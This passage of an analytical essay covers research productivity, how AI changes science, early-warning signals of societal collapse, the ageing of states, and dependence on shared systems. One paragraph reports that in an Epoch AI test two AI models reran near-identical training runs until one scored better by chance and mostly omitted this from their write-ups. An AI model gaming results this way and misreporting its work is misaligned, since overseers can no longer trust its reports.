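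The trend is more believable than the levels. A firm that earns 8.8 cents on knowledge that loses 15 cents of value is wasting money, and it seems unlikely that most American manufacturers did this for fifteen years. Knowledge probably used to lose value more slowly. This fits the explanation given by Ando and colleagues. After ruling out costlier research, higher interest rates and a few other causes, they conclude that firms now make each other's products obsolete faster. For example, VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, came out in 1979 and faced more than 18 rivals before Lotus took over the market a few years later.

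With faster obsolescence, research can be very profitable for a firm while doing much less for everyone else. Suppose a company spends $1 million on a slightly better washing machine and takes $5 million of sales from a competitor. The research has paid off well for the company, but the competitor has lost nearly as much as the company gained, and people's clothes are only a little cleaner. The study also compares firms within the same industry and year, so it would miss a decline in benefits that spread to all firms equally.

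Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. This can be consistent with the fall in patents per inventor that the other study found, because if companies name more people on each patent, patents per inventor can fall even while patents per dollar rise.

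| Output | Effort | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | People named as inventors | Down about 22%, 1974–2005 (Strumsky and colleagues) |
| Patents | Firms' research inputs | Up over 45 years (Fort and colleagues) |
| Percentage growth in chip density | Effective researchers | Down 18-fold since the early 1970s (Bloom and colleagues) |
| Percentage growth of the economy's productivity | Effective researchers | Down about 5% a year (Bloom and colleagues) |
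| A factory's productivity | Its firm's research spending | Effect nearly doubled, 1977–2018 (Ando and colleagues) |

Most of the disagreement comes from the first column. Research looks productive when measured by what firms get out of it, but much less so when measured by what the economy gets. The economy-wide measure is closer to Tainter's question of whether a whole society gets less for its effort, but it also reflects everything that happens after the research is done. Fort and colleagues find that the relationship between firms' patents and growth in output per worker has stayed fairly steady, while the growth not explained by patents has fallen. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may just have become harder to sell.

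### One weak step

Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2021), in *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, offer another reason why growth can slow while ideas remain plentiful. New ideas are combinations of old ones, so the supply keeps growing. But an idea with more parts has more ways to go wrong. In their model,

quality = *P* × the lowest of *X*₁, *X*₂, … *X*<sub>M</sub>

where *P* is the best the product could be, and each *X* is a random number between 0 and 1 that represents how well a firm carries out one step. The worst step decides the result. On average, the lowest of *M* such numbers is 1/(*M* + 1), so a product with one step reaches half its potential and a product with nine steps reaches only a tenth.

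One example is a watchmaker who has to make every part correctly and align it with every other part. A watch with 10 parts has 55 things to get right, and an eleventh part brings the total to 66. The 11-part watch would need to be about 20% better at its best to be as good on average.

The watchmaker could cut the 55 things to 31 by building two separate modules of five parts each and then fitting them together. A completely new design can help even more. Benzell and Brynjolfsson compare a modern propeller engine, whose patent labels 196 parts, with Frank Whittle's 1940 jet engine, which had about 50. The jet weighed less than 50% more but had more than three times the power.

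The model predicts that a few firms will master complex products and increasingly outperform the rest. Payroll data show such a gap growing in three of the four sectors examined, though mergers could have the same effect. The worst-step rule is also too strict for many products, since a phone with a bad camera can still make calls. It suits a rocket or a mathematical proof much better.

In October 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal AI model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs also came in a formal version, which a computer can check line by line. This kind of checking removes weak steps with little effort, but most fields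 have nothing like it; a computer can't confirm, for example, that a lab assistant labelled the samples correctly.

### What AI agents do at OpenAI, and what they cost

AI has clearly increased what researchers can produce, but we also have to count its cost to know whether it has raised research productivity.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures from inside a laboratory on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight. But OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the improvement may come from better delegation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*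 (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports daily use as high as $23,000. If a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day in pay and overheads, median AI use raises that to $6,400, so the researcher has to get more than 60% more done for research productivity per dollar to rise.

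The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each gets about 67% more done. With the AI counted at list price, these rough numbers suggest that output per dollar has barely changed. The AI costs OpenAI less than that to run, which would make the result better, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

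The balance could also shift quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values this use at the same list prices. Two more doublings would bring the AI bill to $9,600 a day and the total to $13,600, so a researcher would have to accomplish 3.4 times as much as one without AI to break even.

Activity has grown much faster than at least one measure of actual research. OpenAI's charts show spending on agents and lines of code rising sharply, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off, as Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. There may not be enough computing power to run more experiments, and the experiments may also have become better, which a simple count would miss.

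The best evidence of faster progress comes from the AI company Anthropic. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort, so Anthropic's productivity rose only if its total effort, including computing, rose less than 1.9-fold. If Anthropic spent three times as much as before, its research productivity fell by more than a third.

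### Inventing a training method

Most of these figures concern tasks that a person has already chosen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could do a whole project, starting with the idea. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on a graphics processor and asked for a new way to train AI models. It then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

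Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, and counting only the part that followed the rules, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups mostly left this out. People would therefore have to check all such work carefully, which adds to its cost.

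Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still fell short of it, so carrying out a good idea is evidently difficult too.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because human researchers try many ideas that fail and the test used one that worked. A fairer comparison would give a group of people the same problem and computing time, and count the failures. The test also covers only one invention.

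*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents took on the central question of an unpublished research paper, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the unpublished paper's authors graded the results and rejected both.

These tests may already understate what AI can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of those tasks were in software, though, where answers are easier to check.

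### Scientists who use AI

The largest study so far from outside the AI companies suggests that AI helps individual scientists more than it helps science as a whole. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics that was about 5% narrower, and papers that built on the same work were 22% less likely to engage with each other. AI seems to draw scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data.

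Ambitious scientists may also take up new tools sooner, so AI probably caused only part of the threefold difference. The study includes decades of older methods, so it provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, tracked researchers' output before and after they apparently began writing with AI. The number of preprints (papers posted before peer review) they produced rose by between a third and well over a half, depending on the archive. Polished prose used to be a modest sign of a good paper, but among AI-assisted papers, more elaborate writing tended to accompany weaker work. Editors and reviewers therefore have more papers to judge and can no longer use polished writing as a sign of quality. AI has also made the number of papers, already a flawed measure of research productivity,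 less reliable.

### When a solution stops being a sign of understanding

Counting solved problems might seem a safer measure, since the number of famous problems solved can't be inflated. Solving such problems has been AI's most striking success. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that AI resolved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics in early September 2026.

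A week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that AI could solve major problems in many fields but called the race to do so harmful. In their declaration, published on Tao's blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they describe solutions as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good test of understanding because it required new insights. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the proof for years, until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will announce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, and that young mathematicians will lose the problems they used to learn on.

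One argument is that the number of solved problems has become a less reliable indicator of human understanding. The count is accurate and the proofs can be correct, but a solution no longer guarantees that any person understands something new.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections will not hold up over time. He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, for example when mathematicians accepted proofs that relied on computers. The classification of finite simple groups, which people produced without AI, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, so in his view needing many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof would not be so new.

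As Nguyen says, mathematicians can study an AI's proof afterwards, and some will learn a great deal from it. But this takes time, and the number of mathematicians is limited. If AI multiplies the number of proofs by ten and the number of people who can explain them stays the same, most proofs will have to wait for an explanation. How much the delay matters depends on what the result is for. An engineer can use a correct algorithm without knowing why it works, but a student who wants to pose the next question usually needs to know why the result is true.

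### From discoveries to wider benefit

Even a discovery that everyone understands may take years to do the public much good. Suppose a new drug takes one year to design and nine to test and approve. If AI cut the design time to a day, patients would still wait nine years, only about 10% less than before, even though the laboratory's productivity had risen enormously.

Economists who blame slow growth on a shortage of ideas have good reason to expect a lot from AI, since it could act as millions of extra researchers. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* questions this view, citing the patent evidence from Fort and colleagues. If firms already have enough ideas and something else limits growth, more ideas may add little, and AI would do more good by speeding up factory construction or clinical trials than by writing more papers.

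## Slow recovery from shocks and the age of states

A society that is losing resilience may take longer to recover from ordinary setbacks, such as a poor harvest or a long strike. If researchers could measure that delay, they would have a warning that doesn't depend on knowing what is wrong. The political stress index covers only the pressures in its formula, but recovery might slow whether the cause was debt, drought or corrupt officials.

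Critical slowing down, an idea from physics and ecology, means that a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point, where it shifts abruptly to a different state. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives the example of a shallow lake, which can be either clear and full of plants or murky with algae. As fertiliser washes in from farms, the lake may stay clear for years and then quickly turn murky. Cutting the fertiliser back to its earlier level may not clear it again.

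### The mathematics of slowing down

Let *x* be the gap between a town's employment and its normal level, measured every month. A simple model of recovery is

*x*(*t*+1) = *φx*(*t*) + noise

where *φ* is the share of this month's gap that remains next month, and the noise consists of new random shocks with variance *σ*². *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) uses the same kind of model for fisheries and other shared resources. Suppose a factory closes and 100 jobs disappear. If *φ* is 0.5, the town is 50 jobs short after one month and 25 short after two. If *φ* is 0.9, it is still 81 jobs short after two months.

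Slow recovery also lets shocks pile up, which makes the fluctuations larger. Multiplying *x* by *φ* multiplies its variance by *φ*², and the new shocks then add *σ*². Once the variance *V* has settled down, it must be the same every month, so *V* = *φ*²*V* + *σ*², which gives

*V* = *σ*²/(1 − *φ*²)

| *φ* | Variance | Months for half of a shock to fade | Share of a shock left after five months |
|---|---|---|---|
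| 0.5 | 1.33*σ*² | 1 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.96*σ*² | 1.9 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 5.26*σ*² | 6.6 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 10.26*σ*² | 13.5 | 77% |

In this model, *φ* is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between each month's value and the next month's. Researchers can therefore use ordinary ups and downs to estimate how fast the town recovers, without waiting for a large shock. As the town nears a tipping point, *φ* approaches 1, so autocorrelation and variance should both rise.

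Variance and autocorrelation can each rise for reasons other than slower recovery. If the typical shock doubles in size, variance quadruples even if recovery is as fast as before. If shocks persist, as a drought does, autocorrelation rises. A rise in both at once is better evidence of slower recovery, though a run of larger and longer droughts could also cause it.

### Tree cutting in Pueblo societies

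The most detailed test on human societies comes from the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the southwestern United States. Archaeologists have recovered many timbers from their buildings, and a timber's outermost ring, if it survives, shows the year the tree was cut. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used the number of trees cut each year between about AD 500 and 1300 as a measure of construction.

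Building came in long waves. In the troughs, communities broke up and people changed their pottery and architecture. Scheffer and colleagues identified five such transformations. For the years before each collapse in building, they subtracted a smooth trend from the yearly counts. They then calculated the autocorrelation of what remained over a moving window, usually 60 years long, to see whether it increased as the collapse approached.

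It increased before four of the five transformations, and so did variance. To check whether chance could explain this, Scheffer and colleagues made 1,000 randomised versions of each series with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations. They estimated a 0.0038 probability, or about 1 in 260, of getting the whole set of trends by chance. This is strong evidence that the trends as a set weren't due to chance, but each rise may not be convincing by itself.

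Bad weather alone doesn't explain the transformations. Every period included a sharp decline in conditions for growing maize that didn't end the period, and one of the collapses in building began before the drought of the mid-1100s. Scheffer and colleagues think growing inequality, violence and shortages near large villages had made these societies so fragile that a setback they could once have survived transformed them.

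The most famous case, the collapse of the 1270s, is the exception. Building had fallen sharply in 1217, during unusually poor years for maize, and stayed low for about a decade. Over the following decades, autocorrelation and variance moved erratically. Then the climate worsened, building collapsed, and the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region. Scheffer and colleagues attribute this departure to climate and outside pressure, but acknowledge that the record may be too short, since they had to use a window of only 20 years. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, estimates from 20 values typically range from about 0.1 to 0.9.

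### From timber to attitudes

The theory behind the Pueblo study is about opinion. Scheffer and colleagues model the average attitude towards change, *A*, as

*A*(*t*) = tanh(*P* + *cA*(*t*−1) + noise)

The function tanh keeps *A* between −1, when everyone is content, and 1, when everyone wants change. *P* is how serious people think their problems are, and *c* is the pressure to agree with others. If that pressure is strong, *A* hardly changes as problems get worse, and then jumps. Before the jump, unrest takes longer to die down after each bad year, so its autocorrelation and variance rise.

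Scheffer and colleagues can't survey ninth-century farmers, and they accept that tree cutting is not a straightforward measure of the farmers' attitudes. They argue only that insecurity and unrest would have affected building somehow. That is plausible, but people also cut timber because a roof had rotted or a family had grown. Other archaeological evidence shows violence increasing towards the end of three of the periods, which fits the theory but doesn't show that attitudes recovered more slowly.

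The growth of building could also produce part of the signal. Dated timbers are a sample of the trees people felled, and the noise in a small sample can hide the correlation between one year and the next. Suppose real building strays from its trend by about 30%, *φ* is always 0.6, and timbers survive at random. The measured autocorrelation would be about 0.19 with five dated trees a year and about 0.49 with 50, even though the society recovers equally fast in both cases. Variance would rise too. The randomised series wouldn't reveal this problem, because their noise doesn't change systematically over time.

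### Mixed signals at Mesa Verde and Zuni

An earlier study, *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016), found warning signs before the departure that Scheffer and colleagues count as the exception. It compared two parts of the Southwest that changed dramatically in the 1200s. At Mesa Verde, in the Four Corners region, the whole population, perhaps 25,000 people, left. At Zuni, people stayed but moved within a generation from small, scattered buildings into planned towns, some with as many as 1,500 rooms.

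Spielmann and colleagues measured how much settlements differed in size by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. This variation rose before both transformations and peaked higher at Mesa Verde. They also measured public spaces, as a sign of how religious and political institutions were changing. Plaza sizes became much more varied at Mesa Verde but hardly varied at Zuni. The size of great kivas, which are large ceremonial buildings, stayed fairly steady in both places.

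Zuni's institutions may have helped people manage the change. Between 1225 and 1275, nearly half of its communal structures were types that only small groups could use. In the next fifty years, none of the 27 recorded structures were of these types. At Mesa Verde, such structures still made up 44% of the total shortly before everyone left, and there was more violence.

These results support the idea that variation rises before a transformation, but they don't help much with timing. Settlement sizes at Mesa Verde first became much more varied in the late 1000s, as immigrants arrived, but the region didn't empty until two centuries later. The jump in plaza variation came in the mid-1200s, when people were already leaving. The data on settlement size come in 50-year steps, so Spielmann and colleagues couldn't test autocorrelation. They also compared many settlements at one time, whereas the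 formula for *V* describes one quantity over time.

### False alarms and missed transitions

Every Pueblo period that Scheffer and colleagues examined ended in a transformation, so their study can't show how often the same signals appear when no transformation follows. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in bee colonies, some of which survived. It first shows that in standard models of a colony, recovery from shocks slows before collapse. Temperature records from real hives also contained signs of slowing, but these barely separated the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better predictor, but still not a good one.

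A warning signal that appears before most bad outcomes can still be misleading. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* reports a 2026 analysis in which 88.2% of the students who dropped out had first shown critical slowing down. We can't tell how well the signal predicts dropout without also knowing how many of the students who stayed showed it.

The record in ecology is mixed. *Distinctive patterns and signals at major environmental events and collapse zone boundaries* (Pálinkás and Hufnagel, 2021) cites a test on 125 long records of marine and freshwater species in which the indicators did not predict abrupt changes well. It also cites work suggesting that the signals sometimes become clear only as a collapse begins, too late to prevent it.

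Even in theory, some transitions come without warning. Recovery slows if conditions worsen gradually and the forces that pull the system back weaken. An invasion or an earthquake can destroy a healthy state without this gradual weakening, and conditions can also change faster than the system can adjust. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe cases in which recovery gets faster, because the range of disturbances the system can survive shrinks while the pull back to normal remains strong. Slowing can also come before a mild, reversible change, so it doesn't indicate how bad the next state will be.

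Detecting the signal takes long, regular records. In their simulations, Proverbio and colleagues found statistically significant trends using 10,000 days of data, or more than 27 years. A single year of data was much less informative, and real hives also change with the seasons. A modern country with yearly GDP figures since 1950 has fewer than 80 values, and its industries, central bank policies and method of calculating GDP have probably changed over that time. Monthly figures provide more values but cover the same recessions.

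Unlike bees, people can react to a published warning about their society, and their reaction could change what happens. If a government announced that its banking system was recovering more slowly from small losses, depositors might withdraw their money and cause a crisis. *Below the Surface* (2026), which proposes using these signals to study the resilience of science, lists this problem among the main difficulties, along with frequent false alarms.

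### Do states age?

States might also lose resilience as they age, much as people do. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death. For each age, they compared the number of states that ended with the number that had lasted that long. If age made no difference, a state would be as likely to end in its tenth year as in its two-hundredth.

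In a study of 324 premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, a person's risk of dying instead doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives past 100, while a few states last far longer than the rest. The title of Resilience's commentary *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) implies that the risk keeps rising after 200 years, which the study did not find. The commentary does quote the study's more careful conclusion that new states have "some benefit of youth" that fades over time.

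Kemp, one of the researchers, reports in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern also appeared in 291 states from the Seshat database and remained when they excluded dynasties. He links it to the Pueblo research, where cycles also lasted about two centuries, and writes that Pueblo populations recovered more slowly from droughts before their collapses. That last claim goes further than the tree-cutting study, which measured fluctuations in building and didn't measure how long the population took to recover from droughts.

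### When a state begins and ends

The 324 states come from *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), whose dates involve a lot of judgement. Kemp explains that they reflect rough agreement among experts, who often don't define what counts as the end of a state. The dataset's endings include Rome's change from republic to empire and changes of dynasty in China. Many of these endings were not collapses in any usual sense.

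The end of the eastern Roman Empire can be dated to 1204, when crusaders sacked Constantinople, or to 1453, when the Ottomans took it. Scheffer and colleagues used both high and low estimates of such dates, which guards against mistakes in dating individual states. CSER, the Cambridge centre that hosts the dataset, also describes a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Even that rule doesn't settle the Byzantine case, because crusaders held Constantinople for 57 years after 1204 while Byzantine rulers carried on from Nicaea and eventually retook the city.

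A consistent bias in which states get recorded would be more serious. States that fail quickly leave fewer traces, and Kemp's criteria require institutions that could work without relying on a ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died would probably not qualify. Suppose that 20% of states really end in every 50-year period, whatever their age, but the records omit three-quarters of those that lasted less than 50 years and half of those that lasted between 50 and 100:

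| Years since founding | Actual endings | Actual risk | Recorded endings | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 50 of 770 | 6% |
| 50–100 | 160 of 800 | 20% | 80 of 720 | 11% |
| 100–150 | 128 of 640 | 20% | 128 of 640 | 20% |

The recorded risk rises for a century and then levels off, even though no state's actual risk rises with age in the example. For the recorded risk to rise for two centuries, the records would have to miss many states that survived for more than 100 years, which seems less likely. Missing states could therefore explain part of the pattern but probably not all of it.

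Another dataset, of 168 empires, shows no ageing. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found that their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, which is what a constant risk of ending produces. In such a distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean, and the median is about 69% of the mean. The empires came close to this, with a mean lifetime of 298 years, a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210. An earlier study of about forty empires also found a constant risk.

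The match depends partly on two entries of about 2,000 years each, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in India. Without them, the mean falls to 277 years and the standard deviation to roughly 245, which is more compatible with some ageing. Kemp excluded both Elam and Venice, another of Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires, because of doubts about their dates or whether they counted as states. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but counts every Chinese dynasty separately. Since these choices affect how long states appear to last, the evidence for ageing is suggestive at best.

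Ciliberti also looked for signs of decline in the empires' size, which he estimated from the number of modern countries they covered. On average, empires that lasted less than three centuries grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended, while longer-lived ones shrank noticeably towards the end. Loss of territory would therefore have given little warning that a shorter-lived empire was about to end.

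We can infer little about modern states from these findings. The 324 states all date from before 1800, when a coup or a disputed succession could end a state as the dataset defines it. Many modern countries replace their rulers through elections, and the state continues. Their ages are also ambiguous, since France could be more than a thousand years old or could date from its current constitution of 1958. Even if the risk rises with age, it levels off, so a country that has lasted 250 years would face about the same risk as one that has lasted 500. Age also can't show whether AI is making a country more or less resilient, because every country ages at the same rate whatever AI does.

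### Frequent downturns in prehistory

Riris and colleagues found that prehistoric populations with more frequent downturns were better at resisting and recovering from them, which fits badly with the idea that repeated shocks wear societies down. The frequency of downturns accounted for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in recovery. Farming and herding populations had more downturns than most others, which Riris and colleagues take as a sign that food production made people more vulnerable.

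However, their measure of frequency is odd. For each downturn, they calculated

frequency = (number of downturns in the region so far / length of this downturn) × 1,000

and then took the logarithm. Before that last step, a region's fourth downturn scores 80 if it lasts 50 years but only 10 if it lasts 400, although the region's earlier history is identical. A short downturn also has less time to become deep. Part of the link between frequency and resistance may therefore mean only that short downturns tend to be shallow. The number of downturns also goes up over time, so if later populations did better because of improved storage or trade, it could look as though they had learned from experience.

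The timescale makes it harder to apply the result to people alive today. The median downturn lasted 98 years, so hardly anyone lived through two, and any lessons had to pass from one generation to the next. Riris and colleagues speculate that downturns strengthened local networks and led survivors to pass on useful practices, but their data can't show this.

In *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*, Cole, Bhagwat and Willis (2014) found a similar pattern in tropical forests, which recovered faster where disturbances had been more frequent over the long term. They note that other research has found that more disturbance slows recovery, and argue that natural disturbances over long periods differ from modern human damage over short ones.

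The interval between shocks matters too. Suppose a shock knocks ten points off a town's employment every five months. If *φ* is 0.5, the town almost recovers before the next shock, and the gap never gets much above ten points. If *φ* is 0.9, the effects accumulate until the gap reaches about 24 points after each shock. Frequent shocks could make people better at recovering, but only if they have enough time to recover between shocks.

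### How AI could change recovery and its measurement

There is no direct evidence yet that AI changes how quickly whole societies recover, so its effects on recovery are conjecture, though how it affects the measurements can partly be calculated.

AI could make recovery much easier to measure by reading repair logs, payment records and satellite images to work out how long each district takes to return to normal after a storm. A country may have one national crisis in a decade, but it has many burst water mains and local floods every year. Timing those recoveries directly would be better than inferring their speed from autocorrelation. But it is conjecture that a country that gets slower at repairing water mains is also closer to a political crisis, and the bee study suggests that dense data may not be enough to predict a collapse.

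AI may also detect warning signals that variance and autocorrelation miss. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe neural networks that can do this after training on simulated tipping points. But such networks will be reliable only if real societies behave like the simulations, which nobody has shown.

Collecting data more often can look like a loss of resilience because it raises autocorrelation. If half of a shock fades in 30 days, autocorrelation is 0.5 in monthly figures and about 0.98 in daily ones. A researcher who joined an old monthly series to a new daily series would see autocorrelation jump, although recovery hadn't changed. More complete records can have a similar effect. *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026) finds that political violence clusters in time in China and the United States, but warns that better documentation in later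 periods raises autocorrelation by itself. The paper therefore repeats its test after subtracting a 100-year moving average. AI could improve records within a few years, and subtracting such a long average would not fully remove the effect of that change.

Faster communication could lower autocorrelation even if people's grievances last just as long. Suppose a weekly index of public anger combines a lasting grievance, with an autocorrelation of 0.9, and brief online outrages that are gone by the next week. If the two have equal variance, the index has an autocorrelation of 0.45. If AI-written posts double the variance of the brief outrages, the autocorrelation falls to 0.30. The country would seem to be recovering from shocks faster, although the grievance fades as slowly as before. Whether AI will affect public anger in this way is conjecture.

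If AI helped engineers find faults, order parts and send crews to the right places, more of the damage would be repaired each week, and *φ* would fall. This seems likely for power cuts and burst pipes, but less likely for a divided parliament. Faster repair would be a real improvement, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that the society could survive a larger shock. An electricity grid that restores power within an hour of an ordinary storm may still have no spare transformers for a much more severe one.

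AI could also handle small shocks so smoothly that people lose practice in dealing with them. If software rerouted power after every minor fault for ten years, operators might face their first serious blackout with no experience of restoring power by hand. This is conjecture too, and the prehistoric evidence gives it only weak support, because learning over centuries is very different from a control-room worker's skill. AI could instead give people more practice if it made realistic drills cheap enough to run every month.

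Automatic correction of small faults would remove much of the evidence about recovery. If software corrected nearly every small fault within seconds, records would show low variance and fast recovery until the software failed. If many cities used the same software, one failure might force them all to restore power by hand on the same day.

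## Synchrony and dependence on a few shared systems

Synchrony is the degree to which parts of a society rise, fall or fail at the same time. One source of it is software that many cities share. A large society normally gets through local disasters with help from places that are doing well, so its size offers little protection when every place is doing badly.

Suppose a country has ten regions, each with a 10% chance of a failed harvest in any year. The regions might be independent or perfectly linked, or half of each region's risk might come from droughts that hit all ten:

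| | Independent | Half the risk shared | Perfectly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Years with no failure | 35% | 55% | 90% |
| Years in which all ten fail | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |

Even if only 1% of each region's risk were shared, all ten would fail together about once in a thousand years, ten million times as often as if their risks were independent.

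The linked country also has far more years without trouble, so anyone who judged resilience by a run of quiet years would rate it above the independent country.

### How 400 people can behave like 20

In *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse*, the anthropologists Marcus Hamilton and Robert Walker measured this effect in small societies. They counted a society as collapsed only if its population was no longer viable.

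In their model, a population's growth rate *r* is the average of what its *N* members contribute through births, deaths and moves. Its variance is

Var(*r*) = (*s*²/*N*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

where *s*² is the variance of one person's contribution and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's. If *ρ* is zero, good and bad luck cancel out, and volatility (the standard deviation of *r*) falls with the square root of *N*. A group 100 times larger is then ten times as steady. If *ρ* is 0.05, growing from 100 people to 10,000 reduces volatility by only 8%.

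Hamilton and Walker used census estimates for 228 indigenous groups in Brazil, the earliest from 1749, which gave them 1,353 periods of growth or decline. Volatility fell roughly with the fourth root of group size, so a group 100 times larger was only about a third as volatile. They calculate that a group of 400 people fluctuates like 20 independent people, which requires an average correlation between members of just 0.05. A population that would be viable with 100 independent members might need 10,000 if its members are not independent.

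Epidemics of measles and influenza caused some of the correlation by killing people in many households at once. Cooperation is another cause, because families who share food and childcare protect each other from everyday bad luck but all suffer when a crop fails.

Some of the measured volatility may not come from synchrony. If censuses miscount groups of every size by 10%, the error makes large groups look less steady than they are. The method also pools the growth rates of all groups of similar size, so if one group steadily grows while another steadily shrinks, the difference between them counts as volatility.

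Hamilton and Walker suggest that shared crops, markets and central institutions have a similar effect in large societies, but they call the wider rule a hypothesis. If we extend their fitted line to a country of 100 million people, its yearly growth rate would vary by only about 0.4 percentage points. Variation that small wouldn't threaten the country's survival, but a single shock that reached everyone might. We can't tell from data on small groups how likely such a shock is.

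### What redundancy and modularity cost

Redundancy means keeping spare parts or capacity that can take over when something fails. Modularity means dividing a system into parts that can fail separately. Both reduce synchrony but cost money in ordinary years.

Suppose a hospital keeps its records on a cloud service that is down 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year. Keeping a full copy with a second, equally reliable provider doubles the bill. If the two fail independently, both are down at once for 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause they share, such as the same faulty router software, both are down for about nine and a half hours a year, which is still much less than 88 hours but more than ten times as long as if they failed independently.

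Ten towns that each keep their own grain reserve are an example of modularity. If each town's harvest typically differs from normal by ten tonnes and each reserve holds 20 tonnes, the towns store 200 tonnes in total. If their harvests are independent, a shared reserve of 63 tonnes gives the same margin of safety, so keeping separate reserves takes an extra 137 tonnes. But one fire in the shared store could leave all ten towns without a reserve. And if their harvests always failed together, the shared reserve would need the full 200 tonnes.

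### Market shares and outages

Market shares are the simplest measure of dependence on a few suppliers. In mid-2025, the research firm Synergy estimated that Amazon had about 30% of the world's cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Economists often square every firm's share, add the results and divide 1 by the total. This gives the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market just as concentrated, which here is between six and seven. A useful figure for AI would need data on which models hospitals, banks and ministries rely on, because a chatbot's public popularity is a poor guide to that.

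Market shares overstate diversity when rivals depend on the same supplier. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected police departments, schools, OpenAI and Anthropic. A ministry that signed contracts with several AI companies could still rely on one company's network.

Outages reveal such dependence more directly. In October 2025, a fault in one Amazon service in northern Virginia disrupted banks, games and messaging apps in many countries for most of a day. Haranas and Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, describe several more from 2026:

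| 2026 | What failed | Reported cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Amazon data centres in the Gulf | Drone strikes | Customers had to move their work elsewhere |
| October | A Google data centre in London | Cable fault, then a misconfigured controller | About six hours; banks, courts and hospitals |
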